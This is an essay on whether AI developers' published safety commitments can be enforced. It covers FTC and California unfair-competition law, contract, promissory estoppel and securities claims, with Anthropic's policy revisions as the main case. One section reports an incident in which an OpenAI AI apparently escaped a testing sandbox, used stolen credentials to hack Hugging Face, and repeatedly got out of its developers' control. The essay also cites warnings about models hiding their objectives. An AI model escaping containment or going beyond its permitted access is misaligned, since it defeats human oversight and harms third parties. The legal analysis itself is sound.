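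Requiring approval could also favour the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

A government can also use a power to approve changes to block safety measures. Just Security quotes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. A developer might therefore need permission to add a safeguard to such a system. A statute modelled on the emergency plan rule would avoid this by requiring approval only for changes that reduce safety.

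Requiring approval might also lead developers to promise less, because they would need permission to withdraw a promise. Since SB 53, OpenAI and Anthropic have already put their more ambitious plans in documents that they regard as voluntary. The NRC limits this problem by approving a plant's emergency plan before the plant opens, so an operator cannot start with an empty one. An AI regulator that could reject changes but not the original framework would be strictest with the developers that had promised the most.

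## When is changing a published safety promise deceptive or unfair?

A regulator without the power to approve changes to a safety promise can still act on what a company led people to believe. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and private parties cannot sue under it. California's Unfair Competition Law bans similar conduct and lets some private parties sue. During 2026 the FTC, several states and a group of nonprofits invoked such laws against AI developers, though none appears to have challenged a revision of a safety framework.

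### Deception and unfairness

Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It judges the overall impression, so an accurate footnote may not correct a misleading headline.

A practice can be unfair even if the company is honest about it. Under the test Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury.

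The FTC can seek an order against a practice from a federal court or through its own administrative process. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ruled that the FTC cannot recover consumers' money through its power to seek injunctions.

California's law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Unlawful" covers violations of other statutes, so a plaintiff might base a claim on SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, though a developer would reply that only the attorney general can enforce that Act. A practice need only be likely to deceive the public to count as "fraudulent". Judges disagree about what counts as "unfair". Some apply the FTC's test, some weigh the harm against the company's reasons, and some require a link to a policy set out in another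 statute.

The state's attorney general can sue without showing that anyone lost money, and can seek up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted misleading communications as separate violations. A developer that repeated a false safety claim throughout a sales campaign could therefore owe far more than the $1 million penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and can generally obtain only an injunction and a refund.

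### Changing a promise after people have acted on it

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, told customers that it would not sell, rent or lend their personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting the information to marketers anyway, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children. That June it rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and kept renting information it had collected under the old policy.

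In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway of deception for breaking the promise while it was still in force, and of unfairness for applying the new policy to information it had already collected. It also charged Gateway with deception for not telling customers about material changes after promising to do so. In a settlement, Gateway agreed not to apply material changes to information it already held unless the customer opted in, and it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. It could still offer new customers different terms.

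Facebook made a similar change on a much larger scale in December 2009, when it made public some information that users had been able to hide, such as their lists of friends. The FTC alleged that Facebook acted deceptively by not making clear to users that their earlier choices would no longer apply, and unfairly by applying the new rule to information people had supplied under the old one. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The final order, in 2012, required it to get users' express consent before sharing their information beyond the limits they had set, and to submit to outside privacy audits for 20 years.

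In February 2024, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI companies that might want to train models on their customers' data. They warned that a company could break the law if it loosened its data practices and told people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The warning does not bind courts, and no judge tested the FTC's theory in Gateway or Facebook because both companies settled.

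The theory leaves companies free to make changes openly if they apply only to the future. New customers can read the new terms, and existing customers who dislike them can leave. But if a company changes a promise quietly, people may keep dealing with it believing the old promise still holds. A retroactive change can be unfair even if the company announces it prominently, because customers cannot take back data they have already provided. For that reason, the FTC required Gateway to obtain consent rather than just give better notice.

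### What if nobody handed over any data?

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, it did not change what it could do with anyone's personal information. The privacy cases are therefore poor analogies, but an older case shows that the FTC's reasoning is not limited to personal data. The pest control company Orkin had sold termite treatments with a guarantee that customers could renew for life at a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it told roughly 207,000 of them that it would raise the fee. Orkin was open about the increase, and the FTC did not accuse it of deception but still held the increase unfair. A federal appeals court agreed in *Orkin Exterminating Co v FTC* (1988).

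Orkin's customers had paid for a promise and Gateway's had supplied their data under one, and both companies kept what they had received after withdrawing the promise. Few people have given an AI developer money or data in reliance on a promise to pause training. The closest case is a business that signed a long contract because of the promise. A monthly subscriber can cancel, and Anthropic's policy, unlike Orkin's contracts, warned readers that the company could amend it.

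The FTC might argue instead that the change put the public in danger. It accepts that a significant risk of concrete harm can count as substantial injury, and bystanders could not avoid a harm such as an engineered virus by choosing a different chatbot. But the injury would come from the company training or releasing a model without enough protection, not from the change that allowed it to, so the charge would be about as strong against a developer that had never promised anything.

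Deception is a more promising charge than unfairness, because a company can mislead people without taking anything from them. Suppose Anthropic's directors had privately decided in January 2026 to drop the promise, and its sales staff had kept quoting it to banks and hospitals until the vote. The promise would have been misleading before the company changed it. A developer can also mislead customers by amending its framework openly but leaving the old promise in a brochure or on a product page.

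The announcement of a change can also mislead. A company that summarizes a revision implies that the summary covers everything important, but Zhu found that Anthropic's account of version 3.0 did not mention 27 material changes. Anthropic would answer that it published the whole text on the same day. That is a good answer to most customers, who would not have cared about most of the 27 changes, but a weaker one to customers who were paying for something that an omitted change affected.

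Anthropic's sparse change log entry for version 3.0 closely resembles Gateway's broken promise to tell customers about changes. Section 5 applies to Anthropic's promise to keep a full log as it does to any other claim, and the FTC could call that promise deceptive if it mattered to customers. The natural remedy would be a complete log, which would not restore the promise to pause.

### Which promises are firm enough to mislead?

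Courts do not punish puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no sensible buyer would depend on it. In *Consumer Advocates v Echostar* (2003), a California court held that a satellite company's claim of "crystal clear" video was puffery. But it let customers sue over the claim that they would get 50 channels, a number they could check.

A private plaintiff who alleges fraud under California's law must also show reliance, meaning that the claim influenced what they did. The FTC and the attorney general do not have to show reliance. The FTC must still show that a claim was material, but it presumes this for express claims and claims that significantly involve safety. The company can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that customers did not care about the claim.

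Developers would argue that a safety framework is a policy document, not an advertisement. Nike made a similar argument when Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued it under the state's Unfair Competition Law over press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2002, partly because Nike was addressing likely customers about its own business. Nike later settled for $1.5 million.

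Three sentences from Anthropic's policies show how much depends on the wording.

**"We will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" (version 2.2).** This promise names an action, a trigger and an end point, so it is not puffery. As far as anyone knows, it was not false while it was in force. The FTC would have to show that reasonable customers took it to be permanent. The amendment clause is evidence against that, but Karnofsky has conceded that the policy could easily look more binding than it was. Whether the promise was material would depend on the customer. A hospital that uses Claude to summarise records probably chose it for accuracy, privacy and price, while a charity may have chosen it because Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer.

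In version 2.2, Anthropic also commits to keeping risks "below acceptable levels." This is close to puffery, because Anthropic decides what is acceptable, but it still implies that the company sincerely believes the risks are acceptable. If Anthropic released a model and repeated this commitment after its own scientists had concluded that the model's risks were unacceptable, the FTC would have a case. Without such evidence, a customer would struggle to explain what they had relied on.

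A court could check Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing (version 3.4) against minutes and emails. If the situation arose and nobody discussed a pause, the statement was misleading, but if executives seriously discussed one and decided against it, they did what they said they would do. Few customers would probably pay more for a promise to consider something, too.

Anthropic went from "we will pause" to "strongly consider" in fourteen months. Whatever its reasons, the newer wording is much harder to sue over.

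### The Hugging Face incident and California's suit

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

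California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI and the foundation that controls it on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. He says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

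The suit challenges a breach and the underlying conduct. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta calls those assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking a policy the public has never seen does not mislead the public, so the state will have to connect these breaches to what OpenAI said openly. Bonta also calls OpenAI's practices a public nuisance, a long-standing legal term for activities that endanger or interfere with a whole community. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. Bonta is also seeking civil penalties.

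OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas in the investigation with public information and redacted documents, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively.

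If OpenAI had rewritten its internal policies a week before the attack, it could have answered the charge that it broke them, but the rewrite would not have helped with the rest of the case. Its public assurances about monitoring would still have been misleading if the monitoring was poor, and the agents would have been just as dangerous. California's unfair competition and nuisance statutes also apply whether or not OpenAI has kept its separate memorandum with the state.

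### The other suits, and the FTC's investigation

Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety when the product encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage violence and suicide. The states are challenging both the claims, as misleading, and the product itself. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

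One allegation in these suits comes closer to a broken safety commitment. The states accuse OpenAI of not fulfilling a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They probably mean its 2023 promise to give a fifth of the computing power it then had to a team studying how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI disbanded that team the next year. Not fulfilling the promise is a breach, since OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it was withdrawing it. But the states cite this as only one of several examples of what they consider a façade of safety, and they would have trouble showing that it affected anyone's decision to use ChatGPT.

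The states want penalties, damages and stronger protections for users. Some also want a court to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless the company can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies for the whole industry (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive under the state's consumer protection laws (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

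Florida, which sued in June, has asked for something like approval power. In September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and by mid-November the judge had not ruled (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)). OpenAI responded with another voluntary promise, saying it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until additional safeguards were in place. It would be open to a charge of deception if it resumed without the safeguards while customers still believed it was keeping that promise, but much less so if it announced the change first.

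The nonprofits' suit of 12 November does not depend on any promise. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair competition on the grounds that their work is dangerous. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups object to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and to any attempt to create AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. They also argue that it is unlawful to release models that could cause a catastrophe, break into other people's computers or escape their developers' control.

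The nonprofits want an injunction that bars each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day the nonprofits sued. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI direct research into more capable systems (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026)). These limits would go much further than version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which allowed training to continue once the safeguards were ready. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters.

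Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund says it diverted resources from other work to deal with AI risks. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted such a diversion as a loss in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, provided the organisation was not spending the money just to prepare its lawsuit. The nonprofits may therefore have standing, but they will find it harder to persuade a judge to halt five companies' research under a statute about business practices.

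Much of their evidence comes from the companies. They quote Anthropic's recent warning to investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Speaking frankly about risk makes a developer harder to accuse of deception, but it also helps a plaintiff prove that the developer knew about the danger. Slowing down carries legal risk too. Bot Mutiny mentions another suit, reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

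The FTC has not yet accused anyone or sought an order. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents and safeguards. The marketing materials would let the agency compare what the companies told customers with what they did, which suggests it is more interested in breaches and conduct than in revisions to their promises.

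Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, also by Curi (2026)). Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. It had also warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Neither of Curi's reports quotes a response from OpenAI.

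### How a settlement could freeze a promise

If the FTC brings a case, it will probably end in a consent order. The company signs an agreement, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The public has 30 days to comment, and the FTC then makes the order final.

The standard clause in an FTC settlement order forbids the company to misrepresent its practices. A developer under that clause could still weaken its safety framework if it told the truth about the change. To keep the developer from dropping a promise to pause, the order would have to include that promise. Suppose the FTC accused Anthropic of misleading customers about how firm its policy was, and Anthropic settled by agreeing not to train any model above a stated level of capability without specified security. The order would still bind Anthropic if it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, as a binding commitment to the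 European Commission would.

The clause would need precise wording. In *LabMD v FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonably designed" data security programme, because a judge could not tell what the laboratory had to do. A duty to maintain "appropriate safeguards" might meet the same objection. But LabMD had fought the FTC throughout, and a developer that had agreed to the wording would find it harder to challenge.

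California's suit could end in a court order with similar terms.

| | FTC consent order | Court order under California's law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual length | 20 years | As long as the judge or the settlement provides |
| Who can modify it | The FTC, at the company's request or on its own initiative | The judge, if the facts, the law or the interests of justice require it |
| Cost of breaking it | Up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate | Up to $6,000 per intentional violation, and possible punishment for contempt |

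Under both kinds of order, each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation. If a court counted only days, a developer that trained a forbidden model for 100 days could owe about $5.3 million under an FTC order, a small sum for a company worth $1.5 trillion. But a federal court could also order it to stop training. The penalty can be much larger when a breach affects many people. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the 2012 order, including by misleading users about how much control they had over their information. It also had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board.

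The FTC can reopen its orders to tighten or remove a promise. In 2023 it proposed tightening its order against Facebook, by then called Meta, to ban the company from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta objected that the FTC could not rewrite a settlement on its own, but a federal judge held that he had no jurisdiction to stop the proceeding. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC had issued that order only a year earlier, under the previous administration, and now said that it unduly burdened innovation.

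A developer's board could not drop a safety promise written into an FTC order, but the next administration could release the developer from it. Customers and campaigners could do little about this, since they can comment on a proposed order but cannot enforce one. It would be harder for a new California attorney general to undo a state court order for political reasons, because they would have to persuade the judge to release OpenAI from it.

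## Can customers, governments or investors enforce the old promise?

Customers normally need a contract to enforce a safety promise themselves rather than rely on the FTC or an attorney general. Anthropic promised the public at large that it would pause training. A court would have to decide whether that promise created a contract with anyone in particular and, if so, whether Anthropic had kept the right to change it.

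### When a public promise becomes a contract

A contract requires an offer and an acceptance. In English and American law it also requires consideration, meaning each side gives or promises something in exchange. The terms must be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them.

A company can make an offer to the whole world. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the maker of the smoke ball, a device that supposedly prevented influenza, advertised £100 to anyone who caught the disease after using it three times a day for two weeks. The advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. Louisa Carlill bought a smoke ball, followed the instructions and caught influenza, and the English Court of Appeal made the company pay.

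Anthropic's promise to pause until it had met the ASL-3 security standard was fairly definite too, but Anthropic didn't ask readers to do anything in return. The policy also included an amendment clause, which suggests Anthropic was describing its own plans rather than proposing a bargain. Anthropic called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0. A company can't escape a contract by relabelling it afterwards, but the label fits the old text reasonably well.

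A bank that pays for Claude has a contract with Anthropic, but the policy would be part of it only if the two sides had included it. Commercial contracts often exclude promises made elsewhere. Even a clause requiring Anthropic to "comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy" would probably refer to whatever version was in force at the time. To hold Anthropic to version 2.2, the bank would need a clause that named that version.

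### Relying on a promise without a contract

Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, American courts sometimes enforce a company's promise even if the company got nothing in return. The person suing must show that the company made a clear promise, that it should have expected people to act on it, that they reasonably did, and that not enforcing it would be unjust to them. The judge can limit the remedy to what fairness requires, which may be only the money the person lost.

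Suppose a safety researcher turned down a better-paid job to join Anthropic because of its promise to pause. Unlike most people who approved of the promise, the researcher acted on it and gave up higher pay. But Anthropic would point to the amendment clause and argue that no reasonable person would have expected the promise to be permanent.

Courts have been cautious about enforcing such promises even when much more was at stake. Ypsilanti Township, in Michigan, gave General Motors tax breaks for its Willow Run car plant, and the company's managers spoke of continued production and jobs there. When General Motors decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to stay. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that order in 1993, holding that the managers had expressed the hopes companies usually express when seeking tax breaks, and had not promised to stay.

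### What a right to amend allows

A company that can change its promise whenever it likes has arguably promised nothing, and lawyers call such a promise illusory. Judges sometimes avoid finding a promise illusory by limiting how the company may use its right to amend.

In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April so that it could compete better, and former managers sued. In *Asmus v Pacific Bell* (2000), a divided California Supreme Court held that an employer can end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits that employees have already earned. The court found that the managers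 had accepted the new terms by continuing to work.

An Anthropic employee who sued over version 3.0 would probably lose for the same reasons. Anthropic had kept some version of its policy for more than two years, and it too said that competition had made the old promise impractical. The employee might do better by arguing that the notice was too short. Pacific Bell gave about six months' notice, whereas Anthropic's current policy allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect.

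Customers have a stronger argument if a company changes their contract without telling them. Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from a company that Talk America later took over. Talk America posted new terms on its website that added charges, required customers to arbitrate disputes and barred them from joining class actions. Douglas used the service for four years before he found out. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the new terms did not bind him, because a customer does not have to keep checking a website for changes to the contract.

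*Douglas* would help a bank whose contract included version 2.2 if Anthropic had posted version 3.0 without telling the bank. The bank could argue that it never agreed to the new version and hold Anthropic to the old one. The case would not help someone who only read the policy online, because it concerns changes to an existing contract. Anthropic could avoid the problem by emailing customers the new version, if their contracts allow changes by email.

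English law also limits how a company may use discretion that a contract gives it. Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP tanker, disappeared in the mid-Atlantic in 2009. His contract provided a death benefit unless, in the company's opinion, he had died by his own wilful act. BP concluded that he had killed himself and refused to pay his widow. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three votes to two. A company using such discretion must consider relevant matters, ignore irrelevant ones and reach a rational conclusion. BP failed this test because it lacked strong enough evidence for such a serious and improbable finding.

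Under the *Braganza* rule, English courts can require a private company to use a contractual power rationally, much as American courts review the decisions of government agencies. If an English customer's contract included Anthropic's policy and its amendment clause, the customer could argue that the rule applied to amendments. Version 3.0 would very likely pass, since Anthropic considered the subject at length and gave reasons that informed outsiders found sensible. The customer would have a case if Anthropic had weakened a safeguard without looking at its own test results. Even then, Anthropic might argue that it had an absolute right to amend, because English judges do not apply *Braganza* to every contractual power.

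### Promises to governments

Anthropic and other developers have also made safety promises to governments, which have more power to punish a company for breaking a promise. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights, but they did not promise to pause training.

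The White House text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments and creates no body to check compliance. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so a developer could argue that the EU's AI Act, or even California's SB 53, has already released it from some of them. President Trump did not undo the commitments when he rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, and in July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing an account of how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments.

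The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 come much closer to Anthropic's old promise. Sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. A critic could say that in February 2026 Anthropic gave up something it had promised to governments as well as to the public.

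Anthropic would have two answers. First, the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds and so decide how much risk is intolerable. Second, the signatories said that their approaches might evolve and that they would publicly explain any changes, with reasons, and Anthropic did explain version 3.0. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but gained no power to enforce them. They would also find it even harder than Ypsilanti did to show that they had given up something in return.

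The US government got a more effective promise in June 2026, after its export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, and that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic cooperated rather than challenge the order in court. The department let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later.

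In return, Anthropic committed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for releasing current and future models. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic also agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, share information about jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for joint research. Anthropic also installed a classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked the jailbreak in question more than 99% of the time.

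The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to restore the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He did not define either condition or set a procedure for deciding whether Anthropic had met its commitments. The government could therefore restore the controls over a broken promise without proving in court that a contract existed, and could do so even if Anthropic had kept every promise. Anthropic has no stated way to end the arrangement.

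This gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep the classifier, whatever its own policies allow. But none of the terms that Spencer Fane lists would stop it from amending its Responsible Scaling Policy. The arrangement also gave customers no rights. One customer, the legal technology company Legion, sued the government because its Canadian staff had lost access to Anthropic's models. HSF Kramer describes the complaint as being about access, not a lack of safeguards at Anthropic.

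### Did companies keep their word to the White House?

A promise can influence a company even if no court will enforce it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well the 16 signatories had kept theirs. They turned 30 passages from the commitments into yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, giving one point per test for sufficient evidence and zero for anything less.

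The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the companies had not agreed to publish evidence, except under one commitment on public reporting. A careful company might keep its defences against theft secret, so the security figures in particular may reflect disclosure more than conduct. The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its commitment or would have done the same without it.

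Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria because the commitments did not make clear what would count as keeping them. A judge asked to enforce a promise to empower "trust and safety teams" would face the same problem, and might conclude that it was too vague to form a contract. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify a goal, the evidence needed to show that a company has met it, and a way for the public to check.

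### What investors can sue over

Investors have an advantage over the public because securities law gives them a claim for misleading statements even if no contract contains the promise. Under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, and that they lost money as a result.

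Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies to the registration statement, is stricter. Investors who bought shares in the offering do not have to show that the company knew a statement was false. The company can reduce or avoid damages by proving that something else made the share price fall.

Anthropic's offering in November 2026 consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each. If a false statement about safety caused the price to fall to $73, the buyers could together claim up to $9.8 billion, far more than any likely penalty under SB 53.

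General statements of values rarely support a lawsuit. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard for promoting its ethics code while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was allegedly breaking it. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2017, holding that such a code is aspirational. Companies face more legal risk when they make safety claims that can be checked. The coal company Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and published a low injury rate. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders alleged that the rate was false. A federal judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

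In *Omnicare v Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can also be liable under Section 11 for stating an opinion it does not sincerely hold, or for omitting facts about the basis for its opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to know. If Anthropic told investors it believed its safeguards were adequate, without mentioning that its own security team had concluded the opposite, phrasing the claim as an opinion would not protect it.

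### When a company's plans change later

Courts also disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made but later became false. In its 1993 annual report, Quaker Oats gave a guideline for how much debt it would carry. It then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, a purchase that would push its debt well above that level, and said nothing about the guideline until it announced the deal. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia let shareholders sue. Two years earlier, an appeals court in Chicago had rejected any such duty in a case about the engine maker Cummins, reasoning that a forecast is not false merely because later events prove it wrong. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Anthropic's headquarters, has not clearly taken a side.

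A safety framework with a definite threshold resembles Quaker's debt guideline, so a listed developer that secretly decided to abandon its framework would take a legal risk in some courts. But a duty to update only requires the company to tell investors. Quaker could have bought Snapple if it had first withdrawn the guideline. Anthropic published version 3.0 with an explanation.

### Anthropic's registration statement

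People who bought shares in Anthropic's November offering cannot complain that the company dropped its promise to pause, because it had done so openly nine months earlier. They could complain if the registration statement misled them about the policy that replaced it. The passages quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contain no promise to keep that policy unchanged. In them, Anthropic warns that any safety controversy "could prove significantly damaging to our business", which would make it hard to argue that safety was unimportant to investors.

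The founders' letter at the front of the filing is more specific. In it, the founders say they held back their most capable model until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026). That is a claim about the past, so a court could check it. If emails showed that Anthropic had held the model back only because it lacked the computing power to serve customers, investors who bought shares could sue. But the founders did not promise to hold back a model again.

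The warnings about risk could also mislead investors. A company cannot describe something as a mere possibility if it has already happened. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at hiding their objectives. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for telling them that its risks had not materially changed when it had just discovered a flaw that exposed users' private data.

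If Anthropic weakened its policy again, whether buyers had a claim under Section 11 would depend on the timing. A court judges a registration statement as of the day it takes effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November. Suppose the filing described the company's current commitment to delay development in certain situations. That description would have been misleading if the directors had privately agreed on 10 November to drop the commitment, but buyers would have no Section 11 claim if the directors first considered dropping it on 10 December.

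To sue, investors would also need to have lost money, and a weaker safety policy might raise the share price. They may be more likely to sue if Anthropic becomes more cautious. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A shareholder who lost money on the news could allege that executives had planned the delay before the offering. That claim looks weak without internal evidence, partly because Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a model to protect the weights from theft, and that safety measures might slow its growth (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*).

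The usual remedy for a misleading statement is money. Under securities law, investors who overpaid for their shares because of the statement can recover damages, but the developer can pay them without restoring the policy it misdescribed.

### When a judge would order a developer to keep its promise

Money is also the normal remedy for breach of contract. A judge orders a party to keep its promise only if money would be inadequate, and is reluctant to do so if the court would have to keep supervising the work. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1998), a supermarket company had promised to keep a shop in Sheffield open until 2014 but closed it in 1995. The House of Lords refused to order the company to reopen it, because the two sides could have returned to court repeatedly over whether the company was running the shop properly.

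A promise not to do something is easier to enforce than a promise to act. In 1852 an English judge ordered the singer Johanna Wagner to keep her promise not to perform at a rival theatre, though he could not make her sing at the theatre that had hired her. American courts have done the same in many cases. A court would therefore be more likely to order a developer not to train a specified model than to order it to "maintain adequate safeguards". Whoever asked for the order would still need a contract, and would have to show that money could not make up for the breach. Showing that may be fairly easy if the promise was meant to prevent a catastrophe.

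### How to write a promise that lasts

Suppose a charitable foundation gives a developer $10 million for safety research, and in return the developer promises not to train any model above a specified capability level until it meets a specified security standard. The grant is consideration, and the foundation can sue as a named party. The contract would still have to address the problems that defeat most claims about version 3.0.

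| Problem | Term that would help |
| --- | --- |
| The developer rewrites its policy | The contract sets out the promise in full, or names a dated version and excludes later amendments |
| The two sides disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold | A named outside evaluator decides |
| The foundation doesn't know what the developer is training | The developer gives notice before every large training run and allows inspections |
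| The developer offers to pay damages and carry on | Both sides agree that money would be inadequate and that a court may order training to stop |
| The promise turns out to be unwise | It expires after a few years unless both sides renew it, and they can amend it sooner by written agreement |

A judge does not have to follow a clause about remedies, but Delaware's courts take such clauses seriously. In 2022 Twitter relied on one when it sued to make Elon Musk buy the company as agreed, and he completed the purchase before the trial. The developer might instead agree to pay a fixed sum for a breach. Because courts do not enforce penalties, the sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the foundation's loss. But the foundation's own loss from a riskier world is almost impossible to estimate.

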